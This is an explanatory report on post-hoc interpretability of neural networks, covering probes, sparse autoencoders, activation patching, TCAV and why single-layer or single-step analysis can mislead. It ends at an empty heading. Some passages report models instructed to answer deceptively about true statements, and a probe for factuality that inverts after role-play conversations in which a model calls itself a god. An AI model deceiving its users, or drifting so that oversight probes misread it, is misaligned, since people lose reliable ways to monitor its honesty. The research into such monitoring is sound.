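# Analysing Neural Networks Across Layers and Time in Post-Hoc Interpretability

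## What does it mean to analyse a network at one layer or one time step?

Post-hoc interpretability is a family of methods for explaining a neural network after training. Without changing the network, an analyst feeds it inputs, records the numbers it computes on the way to an output, and tries to work out from them why it produced that output. The alternative is to build a network that people can follow from the start, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls ante-hoc. For instance, a concept bottleneck model has to predict a set of human-chosen concepts and base its answer on them. Post-hoc analysis has long been the default, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ante-hoc designs. However, it isn't guaranteed to succeed, because standard training optimises a network for prediction, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable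 Language Models* (2026) points out, and nothing in that process ties the network's internal variables to an explanation a person could read.

Most post-hoc methods also examine a small part of the computation at a time: the numbers at one layer, at one time step, or both. We call this single-point analysis. What it captures and misses depends on how a network distributes computation across its layers and time steps.

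### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), combines its entries using weights learned in training, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The vector at layer l and time step t is called an activation, written h(l,t). A layer's depth is its position between input and output, often given as a percentage, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth.

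The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Its layers add to that vector instead of replacing it. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions; in a model that writes text from left to right, it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. In the formulas that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for this update, simplified here by leaving out a rescaling step, the order is:

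h′(l,t) = h(l,t) + Attention(h(l,1), …, h(l,t))

h(l+1,t) = h′(l,t) + MLP(h′(l,t))

Here h(0,t) is the token's starting vector, its embedding. Applying the two lines repeatedly shows that h(l,t) equals the embedding plus every update the layers below have added at that position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running sum. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes the negative of it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at position t into a score for every token in the vocabulary (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).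 These scores are the prediction of the next token.

### Hidden states in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a hidden state along:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

x(t) is the input at step t, and F is a learned function that stays the same at every step. Whatever the network retains of steps 1 to t−1 has to fit into the single vector h(t−1). A transformer has no such bottleneck, because attention can go back to any earlier position directly.

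In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) note that plain recurrent networks and their common variants, the LSTM and the GRU, all have this form. They also include residual networks, with layers in place of time steps. One of their examples is a GRU that judges whether a film review is positive. Its hidden state has 256 entries, and a review padded to 1,000 steps produces 1,000 hidden states. Jeffrey Elman had already studied such a sequence in 1991, when he used principal component analysis to trace the hidden state of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence, as Barez and colleagues recount in their history of the field.

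### The grid of depth and time

The activations form a grid with depth on the vertical axis, time steps on the horizontal axis, and one vector in each cell. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) formally defines this grid for a language model's answer as an array of layers by tokens by vector entries. The one-layer GRU above fills a single row. An image classifier that processes one picture has no time axis, but a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps a vector for each, so its activations form a similar grid of layers by patches.

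Suppose a model with 32 layers processes 1,000 tokens. It produces one residual-stream vector per token after each layer, for a total of 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 vectors. If each vector has 4,096 entries, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 131 million numbers for one input. A classifier applied to one layer at the last token uses one of the 32,000 vectors, or about 0.003%.

It is common to analyse a network at one layer and one time step. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, trains a separate linear classifier on the MLP activations of every layer, always at the last token of the prompt, and reports the layer with the best accuracy. That was layer 17, 14, 10 or 15, depending on the model. Although the search covers every layer, the reported result for each model describes a single layer at a single token position.

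Analysing a single cell loses less information than the figure of 0.003% suggests, because the cells are not independent. The vector at layer 16 and token 1,000 can summarise the whole text, since attention makes it depend on the lower layers at every position. However, it does not record how that summary was formed or what the 16 layers above will do with it. The useful cell may also differ from case to case. Sharma and colleagues say they model the grid jointly because the location and strength of the cues that reveal a false answer vary between responses and between datasets. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) argue that using classifiers on isolated layer–token pairs limits detection, and propose treating the full grid much like an image.

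### Several meanings of "time step"

Researchers use "step" to mean a token position, among other things. These meanings differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

| Sense of time | One step is | What changes between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence position | a token, a reading in a time series or a video frame | the input element; the weights stay the same |
| Denoising step | one pass of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image or text bit by bit | the partly cleaned draft and its noise level |
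| Loop iteration | one pass through a block of layers that the network applies repeatedly | the internal state; the block's weights stay the same |
| Training checkpoint | a saved copy of the network from one moment of its training | the weights; the analyst can hold the input fixed |

Denoising steps and checkpoints add a third axis, because each one has its own complete grid. Loops lengthen the vertical axis instead. For example, a block of four layers that runs eight times produces 32 rows of activations from four sets of weights. Unlike the other kinds of time step, checkpoints do not belong to a single run of the network, so comparing them is a way to study how the network came to compute something rather than how it computes it.

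### Probes, attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and patching

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a statement, from a network's activations, without changing the network. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the recorded activation, W and b are learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into class probabilities. High accuracy can be misleading if the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, which trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the original probe. A related tool, the concept activation vector, is the direction in one layer that separates examples of a concept from other examples.

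An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each element of the input by its contribution to the output. A simple way to compute one for an image is to take the gradient, which measures how much the score for "dog" would change if a pixel changed slightly. The calculation runs backwards through every layer, but the map includes only the gradient at the input. Barez and colleagues observe that such a map can highlight an influential region of a picture without revealing how the network represents those pixels in its activations or uses them across layers.

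Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take an activation apart. An SAE first computes a long list of coefficients, z = σ(Eh + b), where σ is a nonlinear function, and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz. The columns of the matrix D are the features, directions that ideally match one recognisable concept each. There are several times as many features as entries in h, and for any given input nearly all the coefficients should be zero. Training minimises, on average over a large set of activations,

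loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of absolute values ‖z‖₁ penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix each column of D at length one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening the columns to match. A standard SAE learns from activations at one place in the network, so its features belong to that layer. Its reconstructions are also inexact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 between reconstructed and original activations, where 1 would mean the same direction.

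Activation patching measures how a network's output changes when an activation is replaced. The analyst runs the network on one input and stores an activation, then runs it on a second input, substitutes the stored activation at the same place, and runs the remaining layers. The replacement can also be zero or an average activation. If M is a measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, the effect of the patch is M without the patch minus M with it. A large effect is evidence that the output depends on the replaced activation.

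### Basis mismatch

Suppose activations had only two entries, and a network represented whether a sentence is true along the direction (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 20. A probe trained at layer 5 would detect nothing at layer 20, although the information is still there. Basis mismatch occurs when the same information lies in different directions at different layers, steps or checkpoints. Because of it, a low reading along a direction taken from another layer, step or checkpoint does not by itself show that the information is gone.

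Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the residual stream drifts from layer to layer, even though whatever a layer adds to it stays there by default. They compared the covariance of the activations (how their entries vary together) at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open language model. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominate the raw comparison. Without them, the similarity between two layers declines smoothly with the distance between them.

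Covariance alone cannot distinguish old information that has moved from new information that has arrived, but a further experiment by Belrose and colleagues comes closer. For every layer, they trained a "translator", a matrix and an offset that convert that layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates, and then tested it on the other layers. Using a translator on a nearby layer added little error. The added error tended to be larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between added error and similarity. Most of the added errors were small, so in this model the drift is gradual and a linear map corrects much of it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still identifies representational drift as the weakness of reading middle layers with the final layer's output matrix, and treats a learned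 correction of this sort as the standard remedy.

We have less reason to expect agreement between separately trained networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Entry 17 of an activation therefore has no meaning that carries over to another network.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

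A probe can show that information is decodable from an activation, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction as well established in the literature. In the 32-layer example, a probe could decode plenty of information from the vectors after the last layer at tokens 1 to 999, but those vectors cannot affect the prediction that follows token 1,000 because no later attention layer reads them.

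Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found activations that affected a network's answer but that probes could barely decode, and activations in the same network that probes decoded well but that did not affect the answer. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles in simple images until it made no errors. The network keeps a vector for each image patch, plus one for an extra "CLS" token that gathers the evidence for the final answer. Huang and Chang used activation patching on an image with objects A and B and a copy without B, replacing A's activation in the one-object run with its activation from the two-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered little about the count from object patches. In the final layers, probes on object patches exceeded 90% accuracy,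 but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. For the CLS token, probes passed 90% by the middle layers, but replacing its activation changed the answer only in the last layers.

The pattern held over 20 pairs of artificial images, all in a single small model. The null result in the late layers also needs care, because by then the background patches carry the count as well, so replacing one patch may leave other copies in place. Barez and colleagues raise the same caution about experiments that delete information, since an unchanged output doesn't establish that the network didn't use that information.

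Tiwari and colleagues looked for a gap between what a probe reads and what the model's answer depends on within a single activation, at the last prompt token of Gemma's layer 20. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked the SAE features by how closely each aligned with the direction of an existing truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Part of the contrast between shared and probe-only features follows from the design, since the probe-only set excludes the features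 that ranked highest for sensitivity, and on held-out statements the contrast narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The small overlap does not depend on that choice, and it shows that most of the features this probe weighted heavily were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

Reading a signal from a network's activations may give no control over the behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven language models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and reported that pushing activations along the directions found by hallucination probes corrected none of the models' errors. The experiment covered one type of intervention, so another change to the same activations might still work.

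## Why do most explanation methods look at one layer or one step?

Most explanation methods report on one layer or one step, but many use far more of the network than they report on. Explanation methods fall into three groups. Some work at a single layer. Others run through every layer but return only a score for each part of the input. A smaller group returns results for a series of layers or time steps.

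### Methods that work at one layer

A concept activation vector belongs to the layer on which the analyst trained it. So does the usual test of whether a network relies on the concept, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give its definition. In this report's notation, the sensitivity of class k to a concept, for an input x with activation h(l) at layer l, is

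S(x) = ∇y(k) · v

Here v is the concept vector and ∇y(k) is the gradient of the class score with respect to h(l). The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) for "striped" is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Both v and the gradient depend on the layer, so the score can differ between layers.

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, produces a heatmap over an image, but it too starts from one layer. A convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids called channels, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight α(c), adds up the grids A(c) using those weights, and sets negative values to zero:

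map = max(0, Σ α(c) A(c))

Analysts normally use the last convolutional layer, the highest one that still keeps the layout of the picture. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, this layer produces 7 × 7 grids for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so the smooth heatmap is enlarged from only 49 numbers.

Most sparse autoencoders also belong in this group.

### Methods that return a map of the input

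Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score at the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In its simplest form, neuron i in the lower layer receives

R(i) = Σⱼ [h(i)w(i,j) / Σₘ h(m)w(m,j)] R(j)

where w(i,j) is the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the layer above. Suppose a neuron has relevance 3, and its input consists of 4 from one neuron and 2 from another. The first then receives relevance 2 and the second 1. Apart from small losses to constant terms, the total stays the same all the way down, so the calculation yields a full set of scores at every depth. Analysts usually keep only the scores for the pixels. The same goes for plain gradient maps.

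The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) classifies both Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation as saliency maps. This makes sense in terms of what the user sees, but of the two, only Grad-CAM requires the analyst to choose a layer. LIME and SHAP, two other popular tools, need no access to the layers because they alter parts of the input and record how the output changes.

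For a time series, a map of the input has a time axis. Gradient methods give one score to every variable at every time step, but they score each cell independently, as *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out. Such a map can mark a heart-rate reading as important, but it doesn't show what the network retained of it an hour later. Some analysts also remove the time axis. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, starts with 19 channels and 400 time samples, or 7,600 scores per segment. It averages the absolute values of these scores over time, leaving 19 numbers that rank the channels but no longer show when anything happened.

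### Methods that report along depth or time

Lenses translate the activation at each layer into scores over the vocabulary, and crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders learn features that span several layers. These multi-layer dictionaries are still a specialty, taking up one of the ten subsections in Barez and colleagues' chapter on extracting features. *Causal-INSIGHT* (2026) is an example of a method that works across time. It perturbs the inputs of a trained forecasting model and combines the responses into a graph of which variables influence which others in the model, and after what delay.

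A method can account for time and still look at only one layer. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) train features to stay active across neighbouring tokens, but each autoencoder reads a single layer, a restriction they adopt "for simplicity".

### The layers that concept-vector papers use

Single-layer analysis is hard to count across the whole field, but a review by Nicolson and colleagues allows a small count for concept vectors. The review covers work in medical imaging and computer vision, and lists nine papers whose results might depend on unchecked properties of concept vectors. Nicolson and colleagues judge that six of the nine could have benefited from a check of consistency across layers. They add that almost no papers evaluated such properties, and that those that did had built vectors in several layers. The other three of the nine papers,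 by Graziani, McGrath, Pfau and their respective colleagues, are therefore presumably the ones that used more than one layer. That would be a third of the sample, though nine examples chosen to illustrate a problem can't establish a rate for the field.

Several of the six papers look near the end of the network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) trains concept vectors on the output of a pretrained "backbone", for example a ResNet up to its penultimate layer. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same position, just before the classifier. Both replace the final classifier with one that works from concept scores, so they need the vector that the original classifier received. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses the penultimate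 layer, in a ResNet18, when it labels individual neurons with NetDissect, a related method.

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, instead chose the mixed_6h block of an Inception v4 network, without giving a reason. They wanted to know whether the network uses the same signs of melanoma as dermatologists do. That question isn't specific to one layer, so checking other layers would have been more valuable here than in the two papers that replaced the classifier.

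### Cost and the volume of results

Training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of compute. Bhalla and colleagues use a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model whose activations have 2,304 entries. The dictionary is an autoencoder, and its encoder and decoder together contain about 2 × 16,000 × 2,304 ≈ 74 million weights. The model has 26 layers, so a dictionary for each would need about 1.9 billion weights in total, compared with 2.6 billion in the model itself. Someone would also have to work out what each layer's features mean. Cross-layer transcoders are larger still because they need extra decoders for the later layers.

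Concept vectors take much less computation. Nicolson and colleagues warn that analysing all layers "may be computationally infeasible", but their experiment suggests that several layers are manageable. They trained 30 vectors for each of 16 concepts at each of eight layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This required 3,840 small linear classifiers, compared with 480 for a single layer.

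Explaining every layer or time step can also produce more results than people can easily read. Dao and Lee give "too many visualizations" for a single sample as the disadvantage of inspecting layers and neurons. The number grows quickly when a model makes a new prediction at every time step, as models in intensive care do. Each prediction has its own map, so T time steps, F variables and C classes give T × T × F × C scores, according to *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025). With 48 hourly readings of 20 variables and two classes, that is 92,160 scores for one patient. The same paper notes that there is no clear way to combine them over time, which makes it tempting to show the map for only one prediction.

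### Choosing the most accurate layer

Even an analyst who searches every layer may report only the best one, as in the study of hallucination in medical language models. This is reasonable if the analyst picks the layer using one set of examples and measures its accuracy on another. Otherwise, the best of 32 scores is likely to be best partly by luck.

Accuracy may also be a poor way to choose a layer, because it doesn't measure which layer matters most to the output. And it gives little reason to prefer one layer when all of them score about equally well. In the ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues studied, classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer they tested, yet the TCAV scores differed between layers.

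### Directions that do not carry over

Basis mismatch means that an analyst can't train a concept vector once and apply it everywhere. Nicolson and colleagues made this precise. Let f be the computation that turns an activation h at one layer into the activation at a later layer. Two concept vectors, v₁ at the first layer and v₂ at the second, are consistent if

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

for every input. In other words, adding the concept early has the same effect as adding it late. They prove that, for a differentiable f, this requires f to be a linear function plus a term that repeats with period v₁. Neural networks are unlikely to satisfy that condition. Consider a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an entry of 3 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −3 changes nothing.

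They also measured the gap between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in the ResNet-50. It was smaller for concept vectors than for random ones, so the vectors at the two layers have something in common. But the gap did not reach zero, even when they optimised v₂ to minimise it. They speculate that the vectors represent different components of the same concept. Anyone who wants to follow a concept through the network therefore has to train a new vector at each layer and decide whether the vectors mean the same thing, a problem that doesn't arise when studying a single layer.

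### Released tools and inherited methods

Existing tools lead researchers to study particular layers. Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to compare them with those already available on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts trained autoencoders and descriptions of their features. This choice is sensible because a new method needs a baseline, but it also gives the next group a reason to use the same two layers, whether or not they are the most informative.

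Several methods for explaining sequence models were first developed for other uses. Grad-CAM was designed for still images, and *ProtoTSNet* (2025) explains that it needs a special architecture to show both which variables and which moments in a time series are important. In one such architecture, MTEX-CNN, Grad-CAM highlights variables at the first of two stages and stretches of time at the second. *HealthCAT* (2026), which predicts health indicators from wearable sensors, adapts a method for explaining language models by treating each time step like a token. These adapted methods score each step, but the scores are not necessarily good. *ShapeX* (2025) cites a benchmark by Ismail and colleagues that found saliency methods limited in capturing importance over time. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes methods that examine the internals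 of time-series models as a recent line of work.

The usual procedure for training sparse autoencoders discards the order of the text. It collects activations from many documents, shuffles them, and draws batches as if the tokens were independent. Each activation still contains information about the preceding text, but shuffling removes the record of which activations were neighbours, so the training objective can't reward a feature for staying active through a paragraph. Bhalla and colleagues changed the procedure slightly by keeping adjacent tokens together in pairs and shuffling the pairs.

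### The case for single-point analysis

A single layer is often enough. To show that a network represents a concept at all, researchers need to find only one layer where a well-tested probe can read it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the concept may be readable at a different layer or by a more flexible probe.

The work also needs little data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed 50 pairs of images per concept to train their vectors. With eight concepts, their replacement classifier for skin lesions scored 0.947 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the original network's 0.963. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object, a replacement classifier with 170 concepts lowered accuracy from 70% to 52%. They suspect that 170 concepts were too few to separate such similar classes. If so, they would need a better list of concepts rather than more layers.

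Results at one layer are also comparatively easy to check. Lucieri and colleagues trained each concept classifier 20 times and compared the results with 50 vectors trained on random labels. Every concept beat this random baseline when the concept examples came from a dataset of 823 images. With a second dataset of only 200 images, many concepts scored close to the baseline, a sign that their vectors were unreliable.

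*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) calls high probe accuracy necessary but not sufficient for a sound explanation, because an accurate probe does not tell an analyst how to change one concept in the activations without changing others. A concept's vector also depends on the examples used to train it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on two image collections. Most of the vectors identified their concept well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09, so they were almost perpendicular. Repeating the analysis at more layers would not remove this dependence on the examples.

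Working at a single layer can be enough to repair a model. Yan and colleagues built a training set in which every melanoma image had dark corners, an artefact of the camera, and a test set in which the dark corners appeared at random. An ordinary network reached 61% accuracy on the test set. They then projected its final activations onto concept vectors, added a readable classifier, and penalised that classifier for using the "dark corners" concept. Accuracy rose to 83%. Without the penalty, it was 59%, so the concept vectors helped only when someone used them to specify what the classifier should ignore.

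## What does a single-layer or single-step explanation miss?

A concept vector or probe can be accurate at the layer and time step where an analyst trained it and still misrepresent what the network does. In image classifiers, a concept can seem to favour an answer at one layer and count against it at the next. In language models, a probe that separates factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation can score the non-factual ones higher by the end.

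### A concept with opposite effects at neighbouring layers

A TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a concept raises the class score. A random direction also raises the class score for some images, so Nicolson and colleagues compared the 30 vectors for each concept with vectors trained only on random images, whose average TCAV score is usually close to 0.5. A concept counts as a positive influence if it scores significantly above this baseline, and as a negative influence if significantly below.

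Elements is a set of artificial images designed to provide cases where the right answer is known. Each image contains four shapes, and combinations of colour, shape and texture define the classes. The network classifies the images almost without error. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" scored above the baseline at the fourth of six convolutional layers and below it at the fifth. The concept vectors for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both layers, so inaccurate vectors don't explain the contradiction. Since a solid red square is not a cross, the score at the fourth layer is the misleading one. An analyst who looked only at that layer would conclude that crosses make the network more likely to report solid red squares.

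The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed a milder version of the same problem. Near the end of the network, "striped" appeared to favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard", but the network seemed insensitive to it at earlier layers.

To measure how much layers agree about a concept, Nicolson and colleagues took the share p of layers in which the concept scores above the baseline and computed |2(p − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly; a six-to-two split gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 over 690 concept-class pairs in Elements and 0.87 over 96 pairs in the ResNet-50, so most layers agree about most concepts. However, 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less, and an analyst who examines only one layer can't tell which pairs these are.

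The chain rule shows how two accurate vectors can disagree. Let f be the computation between the two layers, J the matrix of its derivatives for a given image, and ∇y₂ the gradient of the class score at the later layer. The sensitivities at the earlier and later layers are then

S₁ = ∇y₂ · (Jv₁)

S₂ = ∇y₂ · v₂

Testing v₁ at the earlier layer is thus the same as testing Jv₁ at the later one. Suppose the gradient is (1, −1), Jv₁ is (2, 1) and v₂ is (1, 2). Jv₁ and v₂ are quite close, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but S₁ is 1 and S₂ is −1.

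J also varies between images in a nonlinear network, so a v₂ that matches Jv₁ for one image may not match it for another. Similarly, a pair of vectors that meets the layer-consistency condition described earlier, f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂, for one h may not meet it for another. Differentiating both sides shows that the condition can hold for every h only if f′(h + v₁) = f′(h). Nicolson and colleagues show that for a sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, no pair of non-zero vectors meets the condition for every h.

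They also generated images that strongly activate each concept vector. For "car", the earlier layers produced box-like shapes unrecognisable as cars, while the later ones produced whole sections of cars. If the vectors represent different parts of a concept, then different scores can both be correct because they measure different things. This explanation fits "striped" better than "cross", where one of the two scores contradicts the way the classes were built.

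The problem also arose in a network that detects melanoma. The concept "ruler", an object in some of the photographs, scored above the baseline at one layer and below it at a later one, although the vectors' accuracies differed by less than 1%. This example is weaker than it looks because no nonlinear step follows the later layer. The gradient there is therefore the same for every image, and each vector can only score exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues excluded that layer from their ImageNet tests for this reason.

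### A truth probe that fails on the word "not"

Language models show a similar dependence on depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements from false ones. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

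Probes trained on simple claims about which country a city is in were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when Poulis and colleagues tested them on negated claims, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of claim. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for a general direction that works for both. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more.

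In an earlier study, Lennart Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12 and described truth as occupying a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this subspace reflects one stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how it represents truth.

### One concept vector for every layer

Nicolson and colleagues recommend training vectors at several layers and comparing them. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, instead combine the layers into one "global concept activation vector". Their method has three stages:

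1. An autoencoder for each layer compresses its concept vectors to a common length.
2. A small network brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and separates them from vectors trained on random images.
3. An attention module merges the results into one vector. The decoders from stage 1 then turn it back into a vector for each layer, which the analyst tests with TCAV as usual.

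The last stage minimises

loss = 3 × Var(s₁, …, s_L) + (1 − cosine similarity)

Here s₁ to s_L are the TCAV scores at the L layers. The cosine term keeps the merged vector, once decoded, close to the vector it replaces at each layer.

The scores become more uniform across layers. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, an image classifier, their standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the training objective directly rewards this uniformity, so it is not evidence that the merged vector describes the network more accurately.

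A better test is whether the method separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. For zebras, He and colleagues give "zigzagged" as an example of an irrelevant concept. Fusion made the scores stable in all three networks but helped separate "striped" from "zigzagged" only in GoogleNet, where the gap between their average scores widened from 0.14 to 0.20. In ResNet50V2 both concepts averaged 0.597 after fusion, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" scored higher than "striped" both before and after fusion.

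Fusion made the explanation harder to manipulate. He et al. altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer resembled those for "striped". The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and the fused score from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the fused score still rose by 43%, compared with 62% for the ordinary one.

Fusion is a reasonable way to average out noise when a user needs one number per concept, but a poor way to find out how a network processes a concept, because it treats real differences between layers as errors. In the "cross" example, it would bring the two conflicting scores closer together and hide the only sign that something was wrong. Elements would be a good test of the method because the right answers are known, but He and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet.

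### Following a factuality probe through a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction that meant "factual" at the start of a conversation still did so later. They kept the probe fixed and changed the time step, here the token position, by asking the same questions after different amounts of conversation. Their main model was Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

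They used a language model to write yes/no questions and to rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, which kept "yes" and "no" equally likely to be correct. After each question, they inserted both answers in turn and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them measure how the model represented an answer it would not have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers.

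If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Suppose a question's factual answer scores 2 and its non-factual answer scores −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin, or −3 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means the probe tends to rank non-factual answers above factual ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The margin on unrelated science questions turned negative. The probe might therefore have been detecting the answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, they retrained it on a mix of questions asked with no preceding text and questions asked on opposite day, always labelled by the facts. Later results come from this retrained probe unless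 stated otherwise.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One came from earlier research and was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. For instance, the answer denying that the model has conscious experiences moved to the non-factual side. The researchers count that answer as factual, which is debatable, and they included the chakras conversation partly because its facts are less ambiguous.

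The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No preceding text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
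| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The change was therefore selective, although the chakras conversation also affected the model's statements about itself. An analyst who checked the probe only on general facts would have found little wrong with it.

### Role-play, stories and later layers

Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. When Gemma itself held the consciousness conversation, the result was similar to that of the replay. In a scripted argument between two models, the representations switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. Adding a final turn in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin in the chakras conversation part of the way back.

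Choosing a different layer would not have avoided the problem. Lampinen and colleagues could reliably decode factuality from about layers 24 to 26, roughly 40% of the way through the 62-layer model. The inversion was already present there and persisted through the later layers.

They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. They trained a separate direction for this at the token before the answer. Steering made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no preceding text, but less likely to do so after the chakras conversation. The direction for consciousness questions had similar effects in both contexts, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

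The inversion was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with no preceding text, so the longer test would have had no usable baseline. The main finding comes from a handful of conversations and one family of models.

### Did the probe ever measure factuality?

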